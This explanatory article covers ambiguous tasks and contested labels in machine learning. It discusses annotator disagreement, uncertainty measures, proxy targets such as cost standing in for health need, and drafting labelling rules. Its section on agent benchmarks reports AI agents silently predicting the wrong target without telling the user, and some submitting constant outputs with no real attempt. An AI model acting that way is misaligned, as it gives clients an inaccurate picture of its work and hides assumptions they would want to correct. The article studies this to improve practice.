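# Ambiguous tasks and contested labels in machine-learning development

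## What ambiguity means here and where it enters

In supervised learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to predict answers from examples that already include them. Each example pairs an item (a photograph, a sentence, a patient's record) with a label, which is the answer. The target variable is what the program has to predict, such as whether a comment is offensive. A developer normally divides the labelled items into a training set, from which the program learns, and a test set, which is held back until the end. The finished program is called a model, and its accuracy is the share of test labels it predicts correctly.

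Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, write the aim as finding the rule h with the lowest risk:

R(h) = expected value of ℓ(h(x), y)

Here x is an item, y is its label, and ℓ is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The formula has only one place for y, so whatever people thought about the item must be represented by that one y.

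For many tasks, the labels come from annotators, people who look at each item and record an answer. When several annotators label the same item, most projects reduce their answers to a gold label, the single label that everyone then treats as correct.

In an invented running example, ten annotators judge a comment from an online forum. Six say "offensive" and four say "not offensive". A majority vote makes "offensive" the gold label and discards the other four answers. Such splits are common in real datasets. Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from Disagreement*, found conflicting labels on 48% of the items in a dataset for part-of-speech tagging (deciding whether a word is a noun, a verb and so on). In a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, the figure was 92%.

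### Four sources of a split

Six to four can come about in quite different ways.

The task may be underspecified, meaning that its description and data permit more than one reasonable reading. Suppose the instructions say only "mark offensive comments". Five annotators look for comments likely to hurt someone in the group mentioned, and all five mark the comment. The other five look for abusive language, and only one of them marks it. LabelMe, a collection of photographs that Uma and colleagues examined, has the same defect. Its eight categories include "street", "inside city" and "tall building", and many photographs fit all three. The majority label matched the gold label on 77% of the images. When Uma and colleagues merged the eight categories into three broad ones, the match rate rose to 95% without any new annotation.

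An item may be ambiguous even when the task is clear. In a dialogue that Uma and colleagues quote, one speaker asks for an engine to fetch a boxcar, then says "send it to Corning". "It" could refer to the engine or the boxcar, and only a later remark about filling it with oranges points to the boxcar. They distinguish such ambiguity from difficulty. The photographs in the CIFAR-10 collection measure 32 by 32 pixels, and people cannot always tell whether a blurred one shows a cat or a deer, even though it shows only one of them.

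Annotators who understand the instructions and the comment in the same way may still label it differently because they have different standards. Uma and colleagues give the example of a tweet reporting a woman's complaint that people assume she is angry because she is Latina. Annotators agree very little on whether such tweets are sexist, and Uma and colleagues call any single label for them "purely arbitrary".

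Then there is plain error. Someone misreads the comment, hurries, or clicks the wrong button. An annotation error is a label that its own author would withdraw, or that no reasonable reading supports. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates error from differing standards with a small equation:

μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ

The answer that annotator i believes to be right for item j is a shared value μⱼ plus a personal offset δᵢⱼ. Error enters afterwards, when the annotator records that belief more or less reliably.

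Unclear tasks, unclear items and differing standards all produce legitimate disagreement, in which one item receives different labels that are each defensible. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) proposed calling this "human label variation", arguing that "disagreement" suggests the views cannot all be right.

Disagreements in real datasets come from a mix of these sources. For OntoNotes, a large corpus that records which expressions in a text refer to the same thing, studies collected by Uma and colleagues attribute 25% of the disagreements to annotator error, 43% to limits of the interface and labelling scheme, and 31% to ambiguous language. The sources also interact. Xu and Jurgens (2026) point out in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works, that the same text can be clear under one wording of the task and ambiguous under another. A count of six to four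 does not show which source produced it, so telling error from disagreement takes further evidence.

### Measuring the split

Entropy measures how unpredictable an answer is. If p(y) is the share of annotators who chose label y, the entropy is

H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

with the sum running over all the labels. For the forum comment, using natural logarithms,

H = −(0.6 × log 0.6 + 0.4 × log 0.4) = 0.306 + 0.367 = 0.673 nats

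A nat is the unit of entropy when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Ten identical answers would have an entropy of 0, and a five-to-five split would have 0.693, the maximum for two labels. By this measure, a six-to-four split is very close to even, which is easy to forget once a majority vote has reduced it to the single label "offensive".

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two sets of shares. It measures how badly a prediction q describes the shares p that actually occur:

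KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log (p(y) / q(y))

A model that gives the comment a 60% chance of being offensive has a divergence of 0 from the annotators. The divergence is 0.020 for a model that gives it a 50% chance and 0.311 for one that gives it 90%. At 100% the divergence is infinite, because the model rules out an answer that four people gave. The result also depends on the order of the two distributions, so swapping the annotators' 60% and the model's 90% changes it from 0.311 to 0.226.

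Klugmann and Kondermann (2025), in *Quantifying Ambiguity in Categorical Annotations*, prefer a measure that is easier to picture, the probability that two randomly chosen annotators will disagree. When nobody marks the item as unsolvable, this probability is 1 − Σ p(y)², which is 0.48 for the forum comment.

### What more data can and cannot settle

Researchers usually divide uncertainty into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more information reduces it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the process itself, and no amount of information removes it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference with a coin and a Swahili word. Someone who does not know whether "kichwa" means "head" or "tail" may be exactly as unsure as someone waiting for a coin to land, but the first person can look the word up (it means "head"), while the second has no way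 to learn the result in advance. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) traces how both terms passed from older work on modelling into machine learning, and notes that neither has a precise definition.

The forum comment involves both kinds of uncertainty. Klugmann and Kondermann treat the uncertainty from sampling only ten annotators as epistemic. Starting with no preference for any split, their Bayesian method gives a 95% probability that between 31% and 83% of the whole annotator pool would say "offensive". A thousand annotators who divided in the same proportion would narrow the range to between 57% and 63%. Klugmann and Kondermann call the split itself ambiguity and classify it as aleatoric, since adding annotators measures it more precisely but does not reduce it.

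The uncertainty caused by a vague task definition is neither clearly aleatoric nor clearly epistemic. If half the annotators read "offensive" one way and half the other, adding new annotators and comments will produce the same mixture of labels, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric. Yet the project's owner can remove much of it by writing "mark only comments that contain abusive language" and asking for the labels again. As Hüllermeier and Waegeman explain, more data reduces uncertainty while the learning problem stays fixed, meaning that the items, the possible answers, the candidate rules and the probabilities linking items to answers stay the same. A decision about the task, such as the new instruction, changes the problem.

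Baan, Daheim and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation*, conclude that the source of uncertainty and whether it can be reduced are separate questions. One of their examples is the variation that annotation guidelines cause. This variation belongs to the data, which people often take to mean that it is irreducible, but it can be reduced. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) takes a harder line, saying that variation from genuine task ambiguity and subjectivity "cannot and should not be eliminated". That is plausible when annotators have different standards, but much less so when an instruction was left incomplete by mistake.

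Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves a related result using a construction in which labels can be observed in two places. In the first, the labels are coin flips. In the second, a hidden bit fixes the label, and the model must predict that label. If all the training data come from the first place, the uncertainty stays at 0.693 nats no matter how much data there is, but one observation from the second removes all of it. Calling uncertainty "reducible" therefore means little without specifying what kind of data would reduce it. Similarly, more labels for a vague task do not reveal which reading the project wants, but one question to the task's owner might. However, Young's hidden bit has a value all along, whereas the task's owner may never have thought about the matter and would then have to choose a reading rather than report one.

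There is some dispute about what to call this uncertainty. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, who write about chatbots whose users have not said what they want, hold that an unknown task is "neither strictly aleatoric nor epistemic", and that no amount of training makes it go away. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, count it as aleatoric for as long as nobody has clarified the request, and then measure it separately. Their split has three terms:

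total uncertainty = average entropy within each reading + average KL divergence of each reading from the overall shares + the model's own shortfall

It also works on the forum comment. All five annotators who thought of hurt said "offensive", so the entropy for that group is 0. Only one of the five who thought of abusive language did, so the entropy for that group is 0.500. The average is 0.250. The KL term is 0.423, and the two add up to the 0.673 found above. The model's shortfall is zero if it predicts 60%. Settling the definition would therefore remove, on average, a little over three-fifths of the uncertainty about this comment.

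This calculation is possible only because the example specifies who held which reading, which a real project doesn't know unless it asks. Vashurin and colleagues have language models generate the possible clarifications instead. They tested whether the middle term identifies underspecified questions, using a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the smallest model setup, it scored 0.78 on deliberately damaged questions, compared with 0.74 for the ordinary aleatoric measure. On naturally ambiguous questions, it scored 0.66 compared with 0.50, which is a real improvement but still makes it a weak detector.

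For someone running a labelling project, the remedy for a problem matters more than its name. If the task is unclear, someone has to decide what it means. If an item is unclear, annotators need more context. Extra annotators help average out random errors. If annotators apply different standards, someone has to decide whose standard counts or keep the differing labels.

### How the single gold label became the default

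Developers often call gold labels "ground truth". The phrase was in use in remote sensing by 1972, for measurements taken on the earth's surface to check what an instrument had recorded from above. There is no comparable measurement for checking whether a comment is offensive.

Small projects could ask one expert to label everything, which Uma and colleagues describe as normal until about 2011. Larger ones paid two or three experts per item and had someone adjudicate, and later ones turned to crowds of cheaper, mostly untrained workers. In the early years of large text collections, researchers assumed that every disagreement came from an error, a bad interface or a badly defined scheme. Under that assumption, a single label is the right goal because removing the noise leaves the truth. A method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979, and that projects still use, builds in this assumption.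 It posits one hidden true label per item and estimates each annotator's error rates against it. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) finds the same assumption in standard textbooks from 1997 onwards. According to *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), majority voting became the default because annotation platforms produced one label per item and most later work inherited the convention, although alternatives were feasible.

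Part-of-speech tagging looks objective, so disagreement over it is some of the clearest evidence against the assumption. Uma and colleagues recount work from 2014 in which Barbara Plank and others found that experts and non-experts disagreed in the same systematic ways, and that increasingly detailed guidelines did not eliminate the disagreement. Ten members of a linguistics faculty, given ten of the items, disagreed on eight. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) claimed that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative", which is a stronger claim than the evidence requires. When 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs were relabelled by about 51 annotators each, the majority label matched the gold label 99% of the time.

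Despite the criticism, the field still treats disagreement as technical noise, according to *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of research published between 2020 and 2025. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* reports the same habit in the data used to teach language models which answers people prefer. In two such datasets, over 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and error alone explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. Yet major public datasets of this kind have one annotator per example or one merged label.

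### From the label to the whole project

In a 2022 paper, Plank argues that relying on a ground truth does damage at three stages: the data encode one answer, training pushes the model towards it, and evaluation checks for it. With the forum comment, the vote produces the label "offensive", training then rewards the model for moving from 60% towards 100%, and the test marks "not offensive" as wrong although four people in ten chose it. Fixing only one stage achieves little. Plank observes that most papers proposing ways to learn from disagreement still tested their models against hard labels, which name exactly one class, and so could not show whether a model had learned the split.

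In this position paper, Plank accepts a single truth where people largely agree, such as on whether an image contains a bird, and concedes that there was still no comprehensive comparison of training methods. Experiments by Uma and colleagues do support the link between the stages, since the ranking of their training methods depended heavily on how they scored the models.

A project meets the problem at seven steps, each with its own open question:

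- Choosing the target: does the recorded quantity match what the project cares about, or is it a proxy, a stand-in for something nobody can observe directly?
- Writing the instructions: which reading of "offensive" should annotators apply, and who decides?
- Collecting labels: can an annotator report doubt, or accept more than one answer?
- Storing labels: does the file keep one answer, the share of votes for each (a soft label), or a list of acceptable answers?
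- Training: what should the model learn to output when the labels conflict?
- Checking the test set: which items have a wrong or debatable gold label?
- Scoring: how much credit does a model earn for the answer that four annotators in ten gave?

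## Choosing what to predict

The owners of the forum in the running example want to find offensive comments, but their database has no column for offensiveness. It records how many users reported each comment and whether a moderator removed it, and the owners could also pay annotators to judge each one. A developer could train a model on any of these labels, but each is only a proxy for offensiveness. Widely read comments collect more reports because more people see them, moderators also remove spam, and annotators may know little about the people a comment attacks.

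Social scientists call the concept that a proxy stands in for a construct. A measure has construct validity to the extent that it reflects the construct and not something else. Often several columns in a dataset are partly valid measures of the construct, but none is valid enough to rule out the others, so a task can be underspecified before anyone writes an instruction or collects a label.

### When cost stood in for need

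The best-known case is from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra appointments and attention from nurses. Places are expensive, so health systems wanted to give them to the patients who would benefit most.

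Estimating how much patients would benefit from the programme means knowing how each would fare with it and without it, so health systems assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. Developers then tried to predict those needs from past data. Nobody records need as such, so they predicted the cost of each patient's care. None of these steps was foolish, because sicker people do tend to cost more.

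Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, together with their diagnoses, test results and costs. A score above the 97th percentile put a patient forward for the programme automatically. The test for bias was whether, at a given score R, the average of an outcome Y was the same for both groups:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

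An algorithm can pass this test when Y is cost and fail it when Y is health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Across the whole sample, care for Black patients cost about 12% more than care for White patients, but Black patients had 58% more active chronic conditions. Because access to care was unequal, less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so a model that predicted spending gave Black patients lower scores than their health warranted.

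Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a programme with no such gap by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. These swaps raised the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%, but a new prediction target would not necessarily achieve the same rise. They also trained models on different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

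Afterwards the researchers offered free help to organisations that wanted to remove bias from their health-care algorithms, according to NIHCM's health-policy bulletin, *Research Insights*. In *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, a commentary on the case, Kusner and Loftus (2020) urged developers to map the causes behind their data, including those that nobody measured, such as access to care. Stoyanovich and Wood assign the study to data-science students in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*.

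A better proxy for need would still leave the first assumption untested, since the sickest patients are not necessarily the ones a programme helps most. Similarly, a school may know which students are likely to drop out without knowing which of them it can persuade to stay. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, point out that accurate systems sometimes fail to improve outcomes. An observational study of one of their examples, Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts, suggested that it had weak or no effects on students' success.

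### Two targets, five patients

The choice of target can matter even when the models make no mistakes. In an invented example, a care programme has two places and five candidates. One model predicts each candidate's cost next year, another predicts their number of active chronic conditions, and both are exactly right.

| Patient | Cost next year | Rank by cost | Chronic conditions | Rank by conditions |
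|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $21,000 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| B | $16,000 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| C | $12,000 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | $9,000 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| E | $4,000 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

Both rankings select B, but ranking by cost also selects A, while ranking by conditions also selects D. More careful testing cannot settle whether A or D should get the other place, because each model predicts its own target perfectly.

A compromise target that combines the columns still contains a decision about who matters more, in the form of a weight that few people will ever look at. If the developer averages the two ranks, B comes first and A and D tie for second, which leaves the original dispute unresolved. If the developer instead rescales each column to run from 0 to 1 and averages the results, D scores 0.65 and A scores 0.60, so D takes second place. That average weights the columns equally, and A overtakes D once cost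 carries more than about 53% of the weight.

### How data scientists settle on a target

The prediction target often changes during a project. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) recounts an earlier study in which Samir Passi and Solon Barocas observed a corporate data-science team for eighteen months. The team kept reformulating its task as it learned which data it could get and which outcomes it could predict. Passi and Barocas described problem formulation as a negotiated translation between a high-level objective and a concrete prediction task.

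Guerdan and colleagues interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care, about how they had chosen targets, and then gave them a hypothetical project to reason through. The interviewees weighed five criteria:

- validity, meaning how well the target captures the concept
- predictive performance
- simplicity, including how easily they could explain and maintain the model
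- portability to other schools, clinics or regions
- the resources that the target required

When a target fell short on one of these criteria, the interviewees had five ways of changing it. The first, which Guerdan and colleagues call piggybacking, is to adopt a target from an earlier project. One interviewee did this for an essay-scoring tool and borrowed the field's usual accuracy measure. The resulting model almost never gave the top mark, although some students rewrote an essay dozens of times trying to get it.

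Composing means building one target from several outcomes. An interviewee who wanted to measure "academic work ethic" predicted students' grades from their test scores and used the difference between actual and predicted grades as the measure. Students whose grades fell below the prediction counted as having poor work ethic. While teaching a first-year class, the interviewee found that these students were more willing to copy homework, which is some evidence that the measure worked.

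Swapping replaces one outcome with another. A researcher predicting complications of diabetes started with heart disease, found it hard to predict, and switched to kidney function. This was easier to predict, but the biological markers used as inputs were closely related to the definition of the outcome, so it was unclear how much the model had learned. The researcher accepted this because the aim was to demonstrate a new method, but would have been stricter with a model for a clinic.

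Bridging replaces an outcome that is hard to obtain with one that is easier to obtain, and checks the second against the first where possible. An online tutoring company used pupils' work on an early lesson to estimate their reading ability, then compared the estimates with the few reading-test scores it had. Refining keeps the outcome but adjusts its definition. One data scientist went through 20 to 30 rounds with a vet to define each animal disease, and would accept final rules that mislabelled 10% of diseases.

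Guerdan and colleagues call all this "bricolage", the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's word for making do with the materials at hand. They contrast it with the usual top-down advice on measurement, which is to define the concept, design a measure, and then collect the data. Most data scientists inherit their data, so they cannot follow that order. Guerdan and colleagues especially criticize requiring teams to fix the target before training any model, which they call "akin to blindfolding the bricoleur".

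Their own interviews also show what can go wrong when people make do with an imperfect target. Several participants had firm cut-offs for predictive performance. One used an AUC of 0.7, meaning a 70% chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Participants had no cut-off for validity, and they relaxed it when a target was cheaper or simpler. The only project that a participant abandoned had good accuracy. Its model learned to predict coeliac disease from patients who had been tested, but doctors had mostly tested people who already looked ill, and the clinic wanted to screen everyone. Measuring accuracy on the tested patients would not have revealed this problem.

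The fifteen participants came from the researchers' professional networks and mostly recalled their own projects. The study is good evidence of how data scientists reason about targets, but it cannot show how often they choose badly.

### The case for defining the concept first

Measurement theorists reply that without a definition and some checks, nobody knows what a convenient column measures. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, make the argument for measures taken from text. Researchers often turn a document into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its content, and treat the distance between two embeddings as a measure of, say, how novel a scientific paper is. Suppose that each embedding e consists of a part c that reflects the concept and a part z that reflects everything else, such as topic or style. The squared distance between documents i and j is then

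‖eᵢ − eⱼ‖² = ‖cᵢ − cⱼ‖² + ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²

A squared distance of 10 between two embeddings might consist of 9 from new ideas and 1 from a change of topic, or the reverse. Real embeddings do not separate the two parts. Under standard assumptions, a model that mixes them fits unlabelled text exactly as well as one that keeps them apart, so determining which model is right requires evidence other than more text of the same kind.

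Li, Yu and colleagues propose a protocol for gathering that evidence. The researcher first defines the concept, lists the likely contaminants, and collects examples that experts agree are high, low or borderline. The measure should correlate with other measures of the same concept (convergent validity), differ from measures of the contaminants (discriminant validity), and relate to outcomes in the expected way. For the forum, a count of user reports should roughly match annotators' judgments of the comments and not simply follow the number of views.

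The two positions are closer than they sound. In the health-cost case, the diagnoses that provided evidence against the target were already in the hospital's records, so no new survey or specially designed measure was needed. A team that lacks data may be justified in using an imperfect target, but rarely in failing to check it. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that teams set a minimum standard for every criterion, including validity, before they start. Teams could still change targets, but it would be harder to gradually sacrifice validity for other criteria. This seems the most practical advice available, though neither paper tests whether its recommendations lead to better targets.

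### What agents do when the target is unclear

AI agents can now do much of a data scientist's work, from reading the files to submitting predictions. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) tests whether these agents notice when a task has more than one reasonable target or metric (the formula that scores the predictions). It takes clearly specified tasks, mostly in the style of the competition site Kaggle, and pairs each with an ambiguous version. The target is unclear in 51 of these versions, and the metric is unclear in another 61.

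One task in the first group is to forecast hourly bicycle rentals. In the ambiguous version, the column "count" is renamed "val_1", a false target called "val_2" is added, and the prompt describes the target only as "value". The other columns also lose their original names. The true target is "val_1" in some tasks and "val_2" in others.

The false target has to be as believable as the real one. Stoisser and colleagues take the input columns least related to the true target, put them on a common scale and add them up to give each row a score. They then assign the true target's values to the rows in order of score, with the smallest value going to the row with the lowest score. For example, if three hours had 10, 200 and 50 rentals, and the second hour has the lowest score and the third the highest, their false values are 50, 10 and 200. The false column contains the same numbers as the true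 one in a different order.

Finally, they add noise until a standard model can predict the false target about as well as the true one. The difference in predictability was at most 0.10 in 44 of the 51 tasks, and 0.30 in the worst case. To check for leftover clues, they tried six ways of guessing which column was true, some using language models. These were right between 49% and 63% of the time, and none was reliably better than chance.

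Five agents attempted the tasks. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Agent | Wrong target, no question | Wrong target, one question allowed | Score on clear task | Score on ambiguous task | Score with one question allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43% | 2% | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 47% | 18% | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59% | 4% | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 4% | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
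| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 24% | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.52 |

The agents submitted predictions for a wrong target on 39% to 63% of the ambiguous tasks. This is unsurprising, since anyone choosing between two equally plausible columns will be wrong about half the time. Their failure to tell the user matters more. Stoisser and colleagues report that none of the wrong submissions came with a warning, although a closer audit found that in 4% of GPT-5.4's runs, the final answer stated the assumption and invited the user to correct it. The other four agents never did this. Some agents did identify the ambiguity while working. Gemini 3 Flash explicitly mentioned it in 64% of runs and then went ahead anyway. On the bicycle task, it assumed that the two columns were two types of customer, added them together and predicted the sum.

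In a separate condition, each agent could ask one question of up to 50 words before it began modelling, and another language model answered truthfully. The answers recovered between 60% and 89% of the lost score. Real clients are slower and less reliable, so the result shows how much the missing fact helped rather than how much asking a real client would help. A real client could answer more than one question, though.

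The tasks with an unclear metric caused smaller losses, between 0.04 and 0.09. In one, the agent must predict whether aerial photographs contain a cactus. The original instructions specify AUC, which rewards well-ordered probabilities, while the altered ones mention only "a standard evaluation procedure". An agent that submits a plain yes or no for each photograph may score lower without knowing why.

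Stoisser and colleagues count 16% to 62% of these runs as silent failures, of two kinds. In 5% to 18% of runs, the model optimised a plausible but wrong metric, and one question cut this to 3% or less. In another 8% to 49%, the model made no real attempt and submitted something like a constant. With one question, this second share fell only from 49% to 46% for GPT-5.4 Nano and stayed at 33% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the missing metric probably did not cause most failures of this kind.

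### When a question helps

An agent that asks about every task will catch the ambiguous ones, but it will also annoy clients with unnecessary questions. Stoisser and colleagues compared a prompt that simply allowed one question with a stricter prompt that warned against unnecessary ones. Under the first prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked about every task, clear or not. Under the stricter prompt, when the ambiguity was in the target, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about 94% of the ambiguous tasks and none of the clear ones. But when the metric was missing, GPT-5.4 never asked under that prompt, and Claude Haiku 4.5 asked only 5% of the time.

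In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including two versions of GPT-5.6, on a wider range of gaps. They rewrote 48 computer tasks so that the goal, the context or the constraints on permitted actions were ambiguous or missing. They ran five models using four harnesses, the software that runs a model's tools and manages what it sees. A run succeeded only if the agent finished the task and respected all the constraints. With full information, 76.5% of runs succeeded, compared with 25.0% when the goal was ambiguous and 12.5% when it was missing.

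The agents received no replies to their questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated what replies would have been worth:

estimated success = (1 − C) × J + C × F

C is 1 if the agent asked for clarification and 0 otherwise. J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 otherwise, and F is the success rate of the same model and harness on the fully specified task. The formula assumes that an answer would give the agent all the missing information. On that assumption, the questions would have raised success by 24.1 percentage points when the goal was missing but only 3.2 points when constraints were missing.

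The difference arises because an agent can finish a task without being given its constraints. When constraints were missing, agents completed 77.5% of tasks, but none of those runs met the unstated constraints. Agents seldom asked for clarification when they could continue without it. An unclear prediction target is dangerous in the same way, because the code runs without error on either column.

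Vague words cause more trouble than missing facts, at least in programming, because a vague word looks like an instruction and is harder to notice than a gap. In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) made three ambiguous versions of each of 750 programming problems. GPT-4o, an older model, solved 89.02% of the clarified problems and 8.94% of the ambiguous ones. Much of that drop was inevitable because the tests still checked for information that the instructions no longer contained. The differences between types of ambiguity are more informative. The success rate was 10.37% when technical requirements were missing, 9.76% when the goal was missing, and 6.71% when a vague term such as "clean up" replaced a precise one.

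*ClarEval* also measures how much questions burden the user. Of the eleven coding agents tested, GPT5-Coder recovered 95% of the missing requirements, on average by turn 1.5 of the conversation. Qwen2.5-Coder recovered 64%, on average by turn 2.4. GPT5-Coder tended to put several questions into one message, while Qwen2.5-Coder asked one, waited for the answer, and then asked another.

Some questions are unnecessary because the answer is already in the project files. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 recorded sessions between users and coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out something that later proved necessary, but 52% of the useful requirements that users added later could have come from the project itself. An agent or a developer should therefore search the documentation first and ask about what remains. *Ambig-DS*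 deliberately removed such clues, so asking looks more valuable there than it would in a well-documented project.

### The choices and their costs

If a developer has two plausible columns to predict and can reach the client, asking is usually the easiest way to choose. But the client may not have a ready answer. The vets in the bricolage study, for example, could recognise a diabetic dog but struggled to state a rule for it. Questions about consequences are often easier to answer than questions about definitions, so "Should the second place go to A, who will cost more, or to D, who has more illnesses?" is a better question than "Do you mean cost or health?"

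If nobody is available to ask, the developer can choose one column to predict and state the assumption at the top of the results, where the client will see it. The note should name the rejected column and explain what would change if the choice were wrong. This takes almost no extra work and keeps the model simple, but the project then rests on a guess, so the approach suits projects where a wrong guess is easy to reverse. One interviewee used this reasoning to justify a rough measure of reading ability, explaining that the model was for improving lessons and that a university admissions model would have needed a stricter standard.

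Combining several outcomes into one score makes sense when the concept has several parts, but someone has to defend the weights, and the score is harder to explain. One of Guerdan and colleagues' interviewees built a combined measure of student "engagement" and found that engineers and product managers distrusted it whenever it contradicted their beliefs about a new feature. Another went back to predicting a single outcome because the extra code for a model with several outputs was unreliable.

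The most informative option is to train a separate model on each target and compare whom they select. This requires data on both targets for the same people, along with more computing and developer time. If the lists are nearly the same, the developer can use the simpler target. If they differ, as they do for A and D, the client can see exactly who gains and who loses, although the comparison can't establish which list is right. When a model will decide who gets medical care, that information justifies the extra work of training a second model.

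## Writing labelling instructions and behaviour rules

Suppose the forum's owners decide to train their model on annotators' judgements. Before defining "offensive", they have to decide whose judgements they want, because annotators can apply the forum's standard or their own. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call annotation prescriptive when the instructions set one standard for everybody, and descriptive when they invite each annotator's own view. (NLP is natural language processing, the use of computers to analyse and produce text and speech.)

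### One standard or many views

Prescriptive annotation suits a forum that wants to enforce a policy. Similar comments should get similar treatment, and users can read the rule and object to it. When annotators disagree, either someone has misapplied the rule or the rule has a gap, and the forum's owners can correct either problem. But writing the rule is hard. The guidelines for Facebook's moderators that a whistleblower shared in 2021 ran to 300 pages, and Röttger and colleagues accept that no guidelines cover every case. The owners may also choose a standard that ignores the people who receive most of the abuse.

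Descriptive annotation suits a researcher who wants to know what different people find offensive. For example, studies cited by Röttger and colleagues found that non-Black annotators were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. But a fair picture of opinion on each comment takes dozens or hundreds of annotators. One of the cited studies recruited 641 people and could show them only 15 examples. It is also hard to tell a sincere minority opinion from a mistaken click when the instructions define no right answer.

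The instruction "mark offensive comments" doesn't say whether annotators should apply the forum's policy or give their own opinion. Some will guess at the policy, while others will answer for themselves. Four votes for "not offensive" might then be opinions or guesses about the policy, so the labels are neither a usable survey nor a consistent application of a policy. Röttger and colleagues think most language datasets have this problem. The choice also affects the definition that annotators receive. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) recommends a looser definition of hate, with fewer criteria, when the aim is descriptive (to collect annotators' own opinions).

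To see how much instructions matter, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20. All of them labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
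| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The kappa of 0.20 in the top row implies that chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement, so the 73.9% observed is less impressive than it sounds.

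The annotators in the middle row were given a definition and asked to apply it, yet they agreed no more than the people who gave personal opinions. A one- or two-sentence definition apparently leaves people to use their own standards. The detailed guidelines did get annotators to apply one standard, although high agreement cannot show that the standard was a good one.

### Drafting a rule against insults

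The forum's owners want to enforce a policy, so they choose prescriptive annotation and start with a rule on insults. To draft it, they define the classes, have several people label a small pilot batch, and collect the comments the labellers disagree on. They then revise the rule or add a class, have the comments relabelled, and repeat until further changes aren't worth the effort.

In a hypothetical pilot, the first draft of the instructions is "mark insulting comments". Four annotators label 100 comments and disagree on 20 of them. The owners ask for their reasons and sort the disputes into groups.

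| Typical comment | Disputes | What divided the annotators | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "That is the dumbest plan I have ever read" | 8 | Does an attack on an idea count? | Only attacks on people count |
| "He called me an idiot" | 5 | Does reporting an insult count? | It counts only if the writer endorses the insult |
| "Happy birthday, you absolute donkey" | 4 | Do friendly insults count? | New class: insulting words, friendly tone |
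| "Well done, genius" | 3 | Is the writer being hostile? | None yet |

The revisions about ideas and reported insults settle 13 of the 20 disputes. In those cases the annotators agreed on what the comment meant and only needed to know what the forum wanted. The new class for friendly insults lets the owners postpone deciding whether to remove them. But every extra class gives annotators more to learn, so a new one is worth adding only if the forum might treat its comments differently.

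It is harder to write a rule for "Well done, genius". If the owners write "mark sarcasm when it is hostile", annotators will argue about "hostile" instead of "insulting". If they write "never mark sarcasm", all four annotators will give the same label but still disagree about whether the writer insulted anyone. That rule only hides the dispute, so someone who later opens the dataset will take the comment for a clear case. The owners may still prefer it because moderators need predictable rules. If so, they should keep the pilot labels and record that the ruling on sarcasm is a convention.

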